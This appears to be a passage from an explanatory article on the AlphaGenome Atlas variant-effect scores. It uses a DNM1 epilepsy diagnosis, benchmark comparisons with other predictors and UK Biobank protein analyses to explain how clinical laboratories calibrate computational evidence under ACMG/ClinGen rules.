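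Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score, according to Kahn. AlphaGenome predicted a false splice site that would add 13 amino acids to the protein made from a form of the gene found only in the brain.

The variant changes the first G of a GG pair to an A, creating AG, the pair of letters that ends almost every intron. If the cell ends the intron there, the 39 letters between the new AG and the usual start of exon 10a stay in the RNA. They form 13 triplets, so the protein gains 13 amino acids and is otherwise unchanged.

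An earlier RNA test of the patient's blood had been inconclusive because blood cells hardly make the affected part of DNM1. The sample contained too little of the relevant RNA to show whether splicing was abnormal, so even a normal result would not have ruled the variant out.

The similar variant that Harms recorded earlier is five letters away and arose as a new mutation in a patient. It changes a C to a G, which also creates an AG, and the protein gains 15 amino acids at the same place. Dynamin molecules work in large assemblies, and researchers think lengthened molecules can interfere with normal ones. This would explain why a mutation in one copy of the gene is enough to cause the disease.

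### The same variant in the other catalogs

GeneBe lists several of the scores for chr9:128225994:G>A. The table adds what follows from each catalog's coverage.

| Catalog | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CADD | 14 | Top 4% of SNVs |
| GPN-Star | −5.3 | The new letter fits less well than the old one |
| SpliceAI | Not listed on GeneBe | The files should have an entry, because the variant is inside a gene |
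| PromoterAI | No entry expected | The variant is thousands of letters past the start of the gene |
| AlphaMissense | No entry | The variant is intronic |
| Atlas (AVI) | 25 | Top 0.3% of SNVs |

AlphaMissense has no score for this variant, although it covers DNM1. GeneBe's *9-128222543-G-C* lists an AlphaMissense score of 1.0, the highest possible, for a DNM1 variant that replaces a glycine with an arginine. That variant also has a CADD score of 32, which puts it in the top 0.1% of SNVs.

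CADD ranks the intronic variant above most SNVs, but a threshold of 20 would exclude it. Its score is also just below 15, the threshold that *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies have no pain* gives for potentially harmful variants. The position is poorly conserved (PhyloP score 0.44), which probably lowers the CADD score.

The GPN-Star score is harder to interpret because it also adjusts for mutation rates and GeneBe does not label it as harmful or benign. If it were just the natural logarithm of a simple ratio of probabilities, like GPN-MSA's score, it would mean that the A is about 200 times less probable than the G. The score still suggests more constraint at this position than PhyloP detects.

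The difference between CADD and AVI would matter in practice. If a patient's four million variants were a random draw from all SNVs, about 160,000 would score at least 14 on CADD, and about 13,000 would score at least 25 on AVI. Even 13,000 variants are far too many to test in a laboratory. The team could shorten the list because the variant is absent from gnomAD and DNM1 was already linked to the patient's type of epilepsy.

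The splicing model Pangolin also flags the variant. GeneBe lists a Pangolin gain score of 0.77 two letters from the mutation, where the lengthened exon would begin. This score would have given a geneticist a specific prediction to test without the Atlas.

GeneBe's automated classification is nevertheless "likely benign". It uses a points system based on the ACMG/AMP rules, the professional guidelines for classifying variants. The variant gains two points for being absent from gnomAD and loses four because BayesDel, a general predictor, rates it as benign. The explanation includes "No splicing predictor data available", even though the Pangolin score is on the same page. The software appears to have treated a missing input as if there were no splicing problem.

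Kahn reports that the variant was reclassified as likely pathogenic after the laboratory experiments. In October 2026, GeneBe still showed the ClinVar classification as uncertain significance, based on two submissions. The new classification may not have reached the public databases yet.

### What the laboratory screen showed

The researchers checked the prediction in the screen of 796 DNM1 variants, including the patient's. The 265 letters they mutated have 795 possible SNVs, so they probably tested nearly all of them. They confirmed the predicted splicing error and found nearby variants with similar effects.

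The screen is stronger evidence than an experiment on one variant, because a model that predicted a splicing error everywhere in the region would have been right about the patient's variant but wrong about the many harmless changes. But SpliceAI and Pangolin did almost as well as AlphaGenome on the same screen, with AUPRCs of 0.940 and 0.939 to its 0.943, according to Switzerland Omics.

The 0.003 difference in AUPRC between AlphaGenome and SpliceAI is too small to matter. If 50 of the 796 variants were disruptive, a drop of 0.15 in the precision at one of them would lower the AUPRC by 0.003, so moving one variant slightly on the list could reverse the order of the two models. All three models were also tested on the same 265 letters, and the ranking might differ in another gene.

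The Atlas's advantage in this case therefore came from AVI's ranking of splicing variants together with every other kind, not from more accurate splicing predictions. The researchers did not have to suspect a splicing problem before they searched. The attribution then led them to splicing, and AlphaGenome's separate predictions pointed to the form of the gene used in the brain. A laboratory that already runs SpliceAI or Pangolin on every intronic variant would gain less from the Atlas in a similar case.

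Covill and O'Donnell-Luria are also co-authors of the Atlas paper, according to the citation in Google DeepMind's documentation. This is normal for a collaboration and gives no reason to doubt the splicing measurements, but it does affect how much we can conclude about the Atlas in general from this case. The team examined several unsolved cases, and DeepMind's announcement describes the one in which a high-ranking variant led to an answer. To estimate how often AVI would help in a typical unsolved case, we would also need to count the patients whose top-ranked variants did not lead to an answer.

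## How the catalogs compare in tests

The DNM1 case shows that a high AVI score can lead researchers to the cause of a disease, but one case doesn't show how often this happens or whether another catalog would do as well. Researchers test this by comparing scores on many variants whose effects they already know. DeepMind and its partners did this in four ways, using ClinVar variants, patients who already had a diagnosis, genome-editing experiments, and blood proteins in the UK Biobank. The AlphaGenome Atlas team calls AVI's performance "best-in-class" on many benchmarks, though its lead ranges from very large to none.

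### ClinVar variants by type

DeepMind grouped ClinVar's pathogenic and benign variants by type and measured how well each score ranked the pathogenic variants above the benign ones. Agentpedia lists the AUPRC of AVI and its closest competitor for five of these types. GPN-Star-V and GPN-Star-M are the versions of GPN-Star trained on vertebrates and on mammals. The 5′ and 3′ untranslated regions are at the start and end of the RNA.

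| Type of variant | AVI | Next best score | Benign variants per pathogenic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | GPN-Star-V, 0.44 | 0.3 with AVI, 1.3 with GPN-Star-V |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | CADD, 0.35 | 0.8 with AVI, 1.9 with CADD |
| 3′ untranslated | 0.50 | GPN-Star-M, 0.18 | 1.0 with AVI, 4.6 with GPN-Star-M |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | GPN-Star-V, 0.86 | 0.1 with AVI, 0.2 with GPN-Star-V |
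| 5′ untranslated | 0.26 | GPN-Star-V, 0.27 | 2.8 with AVI, 2.7 with GPN-Star-V |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how many benign variants are flagged for each pathogenic one, treating the AUPRC as a constant precision. At a precision of 0.76, 76 of every 100 flagged variants are pathogenic and 24 are benign, or about 0.3 benign variants per pathogenic one. By this estimate, someone searching intronic variants with AVI would check about a quarter as many benign variants as with GPN-Star. The reduction is small for protein-altering variants, and there is none in the 5′ untranslated region.

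Scores in different rows cannbe compared, because the score expected by chance equals the share of pathogenic variants, which differs by variant type. If half of the protein-altering variants were pathogenic, chance would give 0.50, and 0.90 would be less than twice that. If one in 100 of the 5′ variants were pathogenic, 0.26 would be 26 times the chance score. Some rows probably depend on few variants, since most variants in ClinVar are coding.

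Intronic and synonymous variants cause disease mainly by disrupting splicing, so AVI's large lead on them probably comes mostly from better splicing predictions.

AVI has a splicing input, whereas GPN-Star has only the aligned genomes. In DeepMind's earlier test on deep intronic and synonymous variants, Pangolin, a specialized splicing model, did almost as well as AlphaGenome. That test used a different set of variants, but the result suggests that AVI's lead would be much smaller against Pangolin. A laboratory that already uses a splicing model would probably see a smaller improvement than the one from 0.44 to 0.76.

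The tie in the 5′ untranslated region also has a likely biological explanation. Many harmful variants there change how much protein the cell makes from an RNA, for example by creating a false start signal for translation. AlphaGenome predicts effects on RNA but not on translation. If evolution has preserved the sequence, GPN-Star can flag such a variant without modeling translation.

The table does not show whether AVI is better than AlphaMissense on missense variants. Protein-altering variants normally include stop-gained variants, which AlphaMissense does not score, so a fair comparison would use only missense variants. AlphaMissense's result of above 0.9 on ClinVar is an AUROC, so it cannot be compared directly with AVI's AUPRC of 0.90. AVI uses the AlphaMissense score as an input, so it should do at least about as well, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

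### When the test repeats the training data

A benchmark is circular if its answers depend on information that the score also uses. ClinVar and AVI have several such links.

The most important is population frequency. Laboratories classify many variants as benign because they are too common to cause a severe disease, and DeepMind trained AVI to tell rarer variants from more common ones. For those benign variants, the test largely repeats the training task. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a test has 100 pathogenic variants and 1,000 benign ones, of which 900 are common and 100 are rare. A score flags 90% of the pathogenic variants, 5% of the common benign ones and 40% of the rare benign ones:

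| Benign variants in the test | Pathogenic variants flagged | Benign variants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common, 100 rare | 90 | 85 | 51% |
| 1,000 rare | 90 | 400 | 18% |

The second row is closer to clinical practice, where laboratories discard common variants before looking at scores. A test in which the benign variants are as rare as the pathogenic ones would avoid the problem. The choice of benign variants can also change the ranking, as it did for GPN-MSA.

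Conservation is another source of circularity, because laboratories count it as evidence and AVI takes it as an input. But GPN-Star depends on conservation even more than AVI does, and CADD uses it too. This circularity raises all the scores' results and changes their ranking only if one score benefits more than the others. For missense variants, AVI also inherits ClinVar's slight influence on AlphaMissense.

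DeepMind reasonably replies that it did not train AVI on clinical labels. Switzerland Omics accepts this but points out that some circularity can remain even after developers remove every variant that appears in both training and test data, because the same knowledge shapes both. Shared frequencies or conservation probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.44 and 0.76 for intronic variants. The splicing input is a better explanation, although laboratories that consult SpliceAI when classifying variants will have made ClinVar somewhat easier for any score that predicts splicing.

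### Patients with a known diagnosis

A more realistic test uses patients whose disease-causing variant is already known and measures how highly a score ranks it among all the variants in that patient's genome. AVI ranked the causal variant in the patient's top 50 in 29.5% of solved cases from the GREGoR Consortium, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

This is a clear improvement, and a specialist can review 50 variants. But one who stopped there would still miss the cause in about seven out of ten cases. Thousands of variants in one genome can score as high as the DNM1 variant did, so researchers need other evidence to identify the cause.

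Complete diagnostic methods do far better than any single score. Stenton and colleagues (2024) describe a competition in which 16 teams submitted predictions from 52 models. The best entries placed the causal variants among the top five in up to 13 of 14 solved families. Such methods can use the patient's symptoms and the DNA of relatives, and some teams also reviewed the variants by hand. AVI uses no information about the patient, so the gap between its results and theirs gives a rough idea of how much of a diagnosis comes from other evidence.

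Solved cases also overrepresent those that existing tools can solve. Some laboratories use CADD to rank candidates, and if this affected the comparison, it probably helped CADD. A more serious concern is that variants in coding DNA and near splice sites are easier to recognize and confirm. Few patients whose disease comes from a distant enhancer have a diagnosis, so the percentages may be a poor guide to how well the catalogs work for them.

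### Genome-editing screens

Experiments avoid the problem of clinical labels. In a saturation genome-editing screen, researchers introduce nearly every possible SNV into part of a gene in living cells, usually one change per cell. They then grow the cells and count how often each variant still appears. If the cells need the gene to survive, harmful variants disappear.

Switzerland Omics reports that DeepMind tested AVI on ten such screens, none of which it had used to develop the score. For each screen, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects. AVI had the highest correlation in eight of the ten. This is unlikely to be luck, because against one equally good competitor, AVI would have the higher correlation in at least eight of ten screens only about 5% of the time, and against more competitors it would do so much less often.

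These screens suit AVI better than the protein experiments used to test AlphaMissense. Many of those experiments put an intron-free copy of the coding sequence into the cell, so a variant can do harm only through the protein. The screens instead edit the gene in its normal place in the genome, so a synonymous variant that makes the cell skip an exon counts as harmful, as it would in a patient. AVI has inputs for both splicing and protein damage, while AlphaMissense cannot score the synonymous variant and SpliceAI cannot score protein damage.

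A count of wins does not show how large each win is. In the DNM1 splicing screen, for example, AlphaGenome's negligible lead over SpliceAI would count as a win. Genome-editing screens also concentrate on exons and the edges of introns, so they provide good evidence that AVI ranks variants well within genes but almost no evidence about the enhancers and intergenic DNA that make up so much of the Atlas.

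### Rare variants and blood proteins

In the UK Biobank study, a team led by Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter tested whether the Atlas helps researchers discover which rare non-coding variants affect human traits. The team used whole genomes and measured blood levels of 2,028 proteins from up to 54,189 volunteers. They analyzed variants with a frequency below 0.1%, each carried on at most about 108 of the volunteers' chromosomes. Many rare variants have only one or two carriers, too few to show whether the variant has an effect.

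Geneticists therefore test variants in groups. In the simplest method, a burden test, they check whether people who carry any rare variant in a region have higher or lower levels of a protein than everyone else. Harmless variants in the group weaken the result because their carriers have ordinary protein levels.

Suppose a region has 500 rare variants with ten carriers each, and four of the variants lower a protein by 1.5 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ.) Across all 5,000 carriers, the average drop is only 0.012 standard deviations, smaller than the expected chance error of 0.014. A filter can change this dramatically, even a poor one:

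| | No filter | Imperfect filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants kept | 500 | 5 | 4 |
| Variants with an effect | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Carriers | 5,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Average drop | 0.012 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Chance error | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Drop ÷ chance error | 0.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 |

The imperfect filter loses half of the variants that matter, and most of those it keeps are harmless. It still makes the result five times as strong. In general, when the carriers are a small part of the study:

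strength of the result ≈ effect × carriers of variants that matter ÷ √(all carriers in the group)

If a filter keeps 1% of all carriers, the square root of the number of carriers falls to a tenth. The filter therefore helps as long as it keeps more than a tenth of the carriers whose variants have an effect. This simplified calculation assumes that all those variants push the protein in the same direction by the same amount.

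Hawkes and the DeepMind team took conventional groups of non-coding variants and kept only the variants in the top 1% of AVI or AlphaGenome predictions. Besides burden tests, they used SKAT, which allows some variants to raise the protein level and others to lower it, and ACAT, which works well when only a few variants in a group have an effect. ACAT-V combines the results for single variants, and ACAT-O combines the results of several kinds of test.

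### From 526 variants to four

The clearest example comes from a region upstream of PLA2G7, which encodes a blood protein that researchers have linked to aging. The team compared AVI there with JARVIS, an older deep-learning score for non-coding variants. JARVIS relies partly on how much people's DNA varies in a region, because low variation suggests that selection has removed harmful changes.

| Filter | Variants left | Test | P value |
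|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| JARVIS | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| AVI, top 1% | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the variants had no effect. Without filtering, the region narrowly missed the study's threshold, which is strict because the team tested thousands of proteins and many regions. Filtering with either AVI or JARVIS brought the P value well below the threshold, and AVI's P value is about 200 times smaller than JARVIS's.

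Carriers of the four remaining variants had PLA2G7 levels that were 1.73 standard deviations lower on average. A drop of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the fourth percentile. The effect size and P value imply that the result comes from fewer than about 20 carriers among the more than 50,000 volunteers. Grouping and filtering the variants made it possible to detect an effect in so few people.

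The comparison with JARVIS is uneven. The JARVIS filter kept 33 variants and the AVI filter kept only four, so part of the difference in results may come from AVI's stricter cut-off. The best results for the two scores also came from different tests. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of variants with each score and apply the same test across many regions.

### What the 22% gain means

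Across all the proteins, the Atlas filters increased the number of rare non-coding associations by 22%. The team counted only associations that remained after adjusting for other associations nearby, because people who inherit a rare variant usually also inherit common variants near it, and one of those could be responsible. After the team also adjusted for single low-frequency and rare variants already linked to protein levels, 241 groups of variants were still significant, and Atlas filters had produced 177 of them (73%).

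More of the associations also came from burden tests and SKAT rather than ACAT-V. The team interpreted this to mean that the filtered groups contain a higher share of variants with real effects, which makes sense because ACAT-V is most useful when most variants in a group are harmless.

Hawkes explains the result by saying that a needle is easier to find in a smaller haystack, according to University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*. That is a fair description, but as the calculation above shows, a filter can greatly reduce the number of variants while discarding half of the important ones. A gain in discoveries is good evidence that the variants AVI selects include more than their share of important ones, but weak evidence that AVI is right about any particular variant.

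The PLA2G7 result is even weaker evidence for AlphaGenome's predictions about how a variant works, because it does not show whether the four variants weaken a promoter, disturb an enhancer or do something else, or in which cells they do it. Switzerland Omics, whose author has worked on these statistical tests for almost a decade, praises the analysis but stresses this limitation. AVI also includes conservation, which could have selected some of the same variants without AlphaGenome's predictions. Repeating the analysis using AVI without the AlphaGenome inputs would show how much they contribute.

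Hawkes then searched for non-coding variants that affect body mass index. Of the hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in the UK Biobank, Hawkes kept the 1% that the Atlas predicts will have the largest effects. The search identified 19 regions of the genome. The AlphaGenome Atlas team presents them as leads for further research and does not report how many regions the same search would find without the filter. Variants that affect body mass index are also much harder to find than variants that affect a blood protein. A variant near PLA2G7 can directly change the level of the PLA2G7 protein, whereas any effect on weight would have to pass through appetite, metabolism and behavior.

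### Developers as their own examiners

DeepMind and its collaborators carried out all four sets of tests, and Hawkes is an author of the Atlas paper. Developers normally test a new score themselves, and this does not mean the results are wrong. But they choose the test variants, the competitors and the cut-offs, and each choice can unintentionally favor their own model.

The GPN-Star and Atlas papers appeared a day apart and seem to disagree. Ye and colleagues, who built GPN-Star, found that it did much better than AlphaGenome on non-coding disease variants. DeepMind found that AVI did better than GPN-Star on four of ClinVar's five variant types. Both findings can be correct, because AVI adds conservation to AlphaGenome's predictions, and the variants that Ye and colleagues used included distant enhancers, where AlphaGenome is weak and ClinVar has little data. Still, a reader who saw only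 one of the papers would get the wrong idea of which approach performs better.

The CAGI competitions use a stricter procedure, in which participants make predictions without seeing the answers and independent assessors judge the results. The first five editions set 50 such challenges, according to *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*. The Atlas would be easy to include because its scores are public and fixed. Assessors could look up AVI for variants whose effects a laboratory measures later.

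Other scientists' early responses mostly praised the Atlas as a resource but were more cautious about its accuracy. Greg Findlay, who works on genome editing at the Francis Crick Institute in London, called it "a great resource" in Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*. Live Science says he was not involved in the project, but DeepMind thanks him and others in its announcement for technical support and feedback. According to Agentpedia, Martin Kircher, one of CADD's developers, told *Nature* that the Atlas will not replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases.

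In SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026), DeepMind's Žiga Avsec says the Atlas's predictions are accurate enough to point researchers in the right direction but should "not be treated as the universal truth". Avsec also says they are less accurate than AlphaFold's protein structures. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* calls the Atlas "far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database.

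### One variant checked by an outside group

*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, October 2026) compared the Atlas with experimental data for a single variant, rs6983267, which replaces a G with a T in a region of chromosome 8 associated with cancer risk. ARGUS is their system for checking predictions about regulatory proteins against experiments. They looked at four proteins that might bind at the variant's position. For two of them, a public database had experiments on people or cell lines carrying both letters, which show whether the protein prefers one.

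| Protein | Experimental result | Largest change predicted by AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| FOXA1 | Prefers the G (15 experiments) | 0.463 |
| RAD21 | No clear preference (5 experiments) | 0.107 |
| KLF6 | No data | 0.240, a decrease |
| SP1 | No data | 0.206 |

AlphaGenome predicted the largest change for FOXA1, the one protein with a confirmed preference, and the smallest for RAD21. ARGUS's own binding model had missed the FOXA1 difference, giving both letters a binding probability of 0.995. For KLF6, AlphaGenome and an analysis of the protein's known motif both indicated weaker binding with the T, while ARGUS's model predicted stronger binding. These results are encouraging, but two proteins at one position are too few to measure accuracy.

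The same lookup shows that AVI is easy to misread. Dutta and colleagues report an AVI score of 0.570 for this variant and interpret it as high regulatory impact, but they don't state which scale it is on. On the PHRED scale, 0.570 would be very low, since about 88% of all SNVs score at least as high. If it is the raw score, its meaning is unclear without knowing where it ranks.

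## How geneticists use the catalogs in research and diagnosis

A clinical geneticist usually sees these scores as columns in a spreadsheet. Each row is one of the patient's variants, and other columns give its frequency, its position relative to genes and whether the parents carry it. The scores help the geneticist decide which variants to examine first. Under strict rules, some scores also count as evidence that a variant causes disease. The Atlas's AVI score is currently suited only to prioritizing variants.

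### From four million variants to a short list

Suppose a child has severe epilepsy, both parents are healthy, and a laboratory has sequenced all three genomes. The laboratory first discards variants that are too common in gnomAD to cause a rare, severe disease. It then looks for variants that neither parent carries, because new mutations often cause such diseases. The numbers below are invented but realistic. The last column shows how many variants would have an AVI score of at least 20 if they were drawn at random from all SNVs.

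| Variants still on the list | Number | Expected to score 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All short variants | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Rare in gnomAD | 60,000 | 600 |
| Rare and absent from both parents | 70 | 0.7 |

A laboratory cannot investigate 600 high-scoring variants in one patient. Among the patient's 70 new mutations, however, chance alone would produce fewer than one high score on average, so a high score there deserves attention. Laboratories need the parents' DNA to tell which mutations are new, and without it they have to work with all 600 variants.

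For recessive diseases, geneticists instead search for two damaging variants in the same gene, one from each parent. They also need a looser frequency limit. A limit of 0.1% would remove the most common cystic fibrosis variant, so laboratories usually keep known pathogenic variants on the list whatever their frequency.

Many laboratories use Ensembl VEP to find out what each variant might do. The program compares a variant with every known transcript of the surrounding genes and reports the consequence for each, such as missense or intronic. It can then add stored scores by matching the chromosome, position, reference letter and new letter. The choice of transcript can matter more than any score. For example, the DNM1 variant that the Atlas helped find looks harmless in the gene's standard transcript but is close to an exon in the transcript that is important in the brain.

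The laboratory also compares the patient's symptoms with those linked to each gene. Software can do this if a doctor records the symptoms in a standard vocabulary. If a child has epilepsy, a variant with a moderately high score in a gene already linked to that type of epilepsy is usually more interesting than one with a very high score in a gene not linked to any known disease.

Clinical geneticists still put most weight on the link between gene and disease. Goel, Dudding-Byth and Kamien (2026), in *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, argue that diagnosis should still rest on a pathogenic variant in a well-established disease gene. They would judge an AI method by whether it performs a particular task better than simpler methods do.

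### Where laboratories find the scores

Many laboratories use dbNSFP, a free database that gathers many predictors' scores in one table, to avoid looking up each predictor separately. Version 4.1, from 2020, has 36 prediction scores for 84,013,093 SNVs, all of which could change a protein or are in splice sites. This is less than 1% of the SNVs in the Atlas. Later versions added newer predictors, including AlphaMissense.

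The table also converts each score to a *rankscore*, which shows where a variant ranks among the others in dbNSFP. Rankscores make different predictors easier to compare, but a REVEL rankscore of 0.8 is not the same as a REVEL score of 0.8, so a laboratory that applies a published REVEL threshold to the rankscore column will misjudge the evidence.

Geneticists can also find AlphaMissense in databases they already use. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes how the European Bioinformatics Institute added the scores to several of its services by June 2024:

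| Service | What a user sees |
|---|---|
| Ensembl VEP | A score for each missense variant in the user's list |
| UniProt | Scores beside known functional sites in the protein |
| ProtVar | Scores with other information about the affected amino acid |
| DECIPHER | A score and class on the page for a patient's variant |
| AlphaFold Database | Average scores at each position on the predicted structure |

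The averages can show that high scores cluster in one part of a protein, perhaps where it binds another molecule. They are less useful for judging a particular variant, because one substitution at a position may be harmless and another severe.

DECIPHER, which helps clinicians share information about rare disease patients, shows AlphaMissense scores only for the standard version of each protein, according to EMBL-EBI's *DECIPHER v11.26 release*. It warns that the predictions are not validated or approved for clinical use. Expert groups have still worked out how laboratories can use AlphaMissense in clinical classification, but laboratories must take responsibility for interpreting the scores.

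When the Atlas opened, EMBL-EBI's director, Ewan Birney, told Kahn that the institute was working to add AVI to Ensembl VEP. Birney said that such tools are most valuable when "open and plugged into the wider data ecosystem". A research laboratory can also add the AVI scores to VEP itself, because VEP accepts custom tables and DeepMind offers the scores as a file.

### How a score becomes evidence

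Laboratories in many countries classify variants using rules that two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP, published in 2015. The rules contain 28 criteria, each with a short code. PP3 applies when computer predictions suggest that a variant is harmful, and BP4 when they suggest that it is harmless. Other criteria cover evidence such as population frequency, inheritance and laboratory experiments.

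The 2015 rules allowed computer predictions to count only as *supporting* evidence, the weakest level. They also limited laboratories to using PP3 once per variant, because many predictors rely on the same information. ClinGen, an American program that refines the rules, later allowed some scores to count as stronger evidence after establishing how strongly a given score favors one classification over the other.

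Geneticists can express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. If a score is four times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones, its likelihood ratio is four, and it multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by four. In a 2022 ClinGen study, Vikas Pejaver and colleagues started from a probability of 4.41%, their estimate of the share of rare missense variants in disease genes that are pathogenic. The table shows the likelihood ratio needed for each level of evidence and the probability after adding that evidence alone. The points in the table come from a widely used version of the rules.

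| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.8 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98% |

Each point multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by about 2.4, and evidence that it is benign subtracts points. A variant needs six points, equivalent to a probability of about 90%, to count as likely pathogenic. With zero to five points, it remains a variant of uncertain significance.

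To calibrate a predictor, the researchers collected classified missense variants from ClinVar, leaving out those the predictor had trained on. At each score, they compared the numbers of pathogenic and benign variants with similar scores. If a test set has equal numbers of both, and a narrow range of scores contains 80 pathogenic variants and 20 benign ones, the likelihood ratio in that range is four, which is enough for supporting evidence but too low for moderate. The researchers also required a cautious estimate of the ratio to pass the threshold, so that chance results from a few variants could not raise the strength of the evidence.

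The 2022 study calibrated REVEL and several other predictors. Timothy Bergquist and colleagues later did the same for AlphaMissense:

| Evidence | REVEL | AlphaMissense |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, very strong | 0.003 or less | None |
| Benign, strong | 0.004 to 0.016 | 0.070 or less |
| Benign, moderate | 0.017 to 0.183 | 0.071 to 0.099 |
| Benign, supporting | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 |
| No evidence | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 |
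| Pathogenic, supporting | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 |
| Pathogenic, moderate | 0.773 to 0.931 | 0.906 to 0.989 |
| Pathogenic, strong | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |

These thresholds are much stricter than DeepMind's own classes. An AlphaMissense score of 0.7 falls in the "likely pathogenic" class but does not count as evidence under ClinGen's thresholds. DeepMind's 90% precision applies to the class as a whole, whereas ClinGen looks only at variants with similar scores.

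CADD is an even clearer example of why a laboratory cannot guess a threshold. The 2022 study found that a missense variant's CADD score supports a pathogenic classification if it is at least 25.3 and a benign one if it is 22.7 or less. A score of 20 therefore supports a benign classification, even though it puts the variant in the top 1% of all possible SNVs. Most possible SNVs are non-coding and have low scores, so an ordinary missense variant ranks high among them.

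### Two predictors, one variant

Predictors can disagree about the strength of evidence for the same variant. *Rare endocannabinoid system variants identified by whole-exome sequencing and structural modeling* lists two missense variants in the enzyme FAAH from patients with severe obesity. The last two columns apply the ClinGen thresholds above:

| Change in FAAH | AlphaMissense | REVEL | Evidence from AlphaMissense | Evidence from REVEL |
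|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine 326 to proline | 0.884 | 0.76 | Supporting | Supporting |
| Proline 546 to leucine | 0.538 | 0.86 | None | Moderate |

For the second variant, a laboratory could get zero points or two depending on the predictor. If it checked both and always used the more alarming result, it would tend to exaggerate the evidence. ClinGen therefore advises laboratories to choose one predictor for missense variants before looking at the scores.

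The study labels the AlphaMissense score of 0.884 as moderate evidence, so it must have used different thresholds. The choice of thresholds doesn't change the result here. The study lists both variants as of uncertain significance, based on PP3 and their rarity. Even strong computational evidence would give only four points, and ClinGen recommends one point for rarity. That total of five is too low for a laboratory to call such a variant likely pathogenic without something more, such as an experiment or family evidence.

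ClinGen's thresholds also assume that the laboratory is looking at a plausible gene. If one of 60,000 rare variants in a genome causes the disease, each has a one in 60,000 chance of being the cause before anyone looks at a score. Strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 33.5, raises this only to about one in 1,800. If the cause is one of 70 new mutations, the same evidence raises a variant's chance to about one in three. A laboratory that picks the highest score from a whole genome and treats it as ordinary PP3 evidence will be too confident that the variant causes the disease.

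### Splicing and other non-coding variants

Illumina's suggested SpliceAI cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 help users choose how many variants to investigate. ClinGen's splicing group set separate thresholds for classifying variants in 2023. A score of 0.2 or more is supporting evidence for pathogenicity, and a score of 0.1 or less is supporting evidence for a benign classification. Scores between these values are evidence for neither. For example, a missense variant in the gene NAAA from the obesity study has a SpliceAI score of 0.17, which the study marks as uncertain.

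Under this guidance, a SpliceAI score of 0.95 adds no more points than one of 0.25, although the higher score is a much better reason to test the RNA. An RNA experiment that shows a damaging splicing error can provide far stronger evidence than either score. Laboratories assess variants in the first or last two letters of an intron under another criterion, PVS1, because changes there often destroy a splice site, and they do not add PP3 for the same predicted effect.

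Variants in promoters and enhancers are harder to interpret because a laboratory first has to know which gene the element controls. In their 2022 recommendations for non-coding variants, Jamie Ellingford and colleagues advise clinical laboratories to consider a regulatory variant only when good evidence links the regulatory element to a gene and that gene is associated with a disease that fits the patient. Linking a distant enhancer to its gene may require an experiment in the right cell type. The Atlas can suggest a link, but its prediction alone does not meet the recommended standard.

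AVI does not appear to have a ClinGen calibration yet. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) notes that AlphaGenome's developers also provide no calibrated effect-size threshold for its regulatory scores and say that calibration may differ between types of variant and prediction. Users therefore choose their own cut-offs.

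Researchers would probably need separate thresholds for missense, splicing, promoter and enhancer variants to calibrate AVI. A single threshold could easily mislead, as it does with CADD, where a score of 20 sounds alarming but supports a benign classification for a missense variant. ClinVar has enough missense variants to set these thresholds, and probably enough splicing variants, but it has far fewer regulatory variants, especially in distant enhancers.

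For now, a laboratory can use AVI to find a candidate and then classify it using other evidence. The DNM1 variant was handled this way, and was reclassified as likely pathogenic only after experiments confirmed the splicing error. According to Kahn, the Atlas paper describes the resource as a research tool that can provide only part of the evidence for a diagnosis. A points-based revision of the 2015 rules has been in preparation for several years. ClinGen set the thresholds above for the 2015 codes, so laboratories will need to check them against any new version.

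### Counting the same evidence twice

If two predictors use the same information, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a laboratory finds a rare missense variant with high scores from three predictors. It treats each as separate evidence and invents a threshold for AVI:

| Evidence | Careless count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense score of 0.93 | 2 | 2 |
| REVEL score of 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
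| High AVI score | 2 | 0 |
| Absent from gnomAD | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |
| Probability of pathogenicity | 96% | 39% |

Multiplying the three likelihood ratios as if they were independent makes the variant likely pathogenic, when it should remain uncertain. The second predictor's ratio should reflect only the information it adds to the first score. If the two predictors were identical, the second would add nothing, so its likelihood ratio would be one.

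AVI overlaps with many other kinds of evidence because its inputs include AlphaMissense, conservation and predicted splicing changes. How much it overlaps depends on what a laboratory cites beside it:

| Evidence beside AVI | Overlap |
|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | Very high for missense variants, because its score is an input |
| PhyloP, PhastCons or GPN | High, because AVI also uses conservation |
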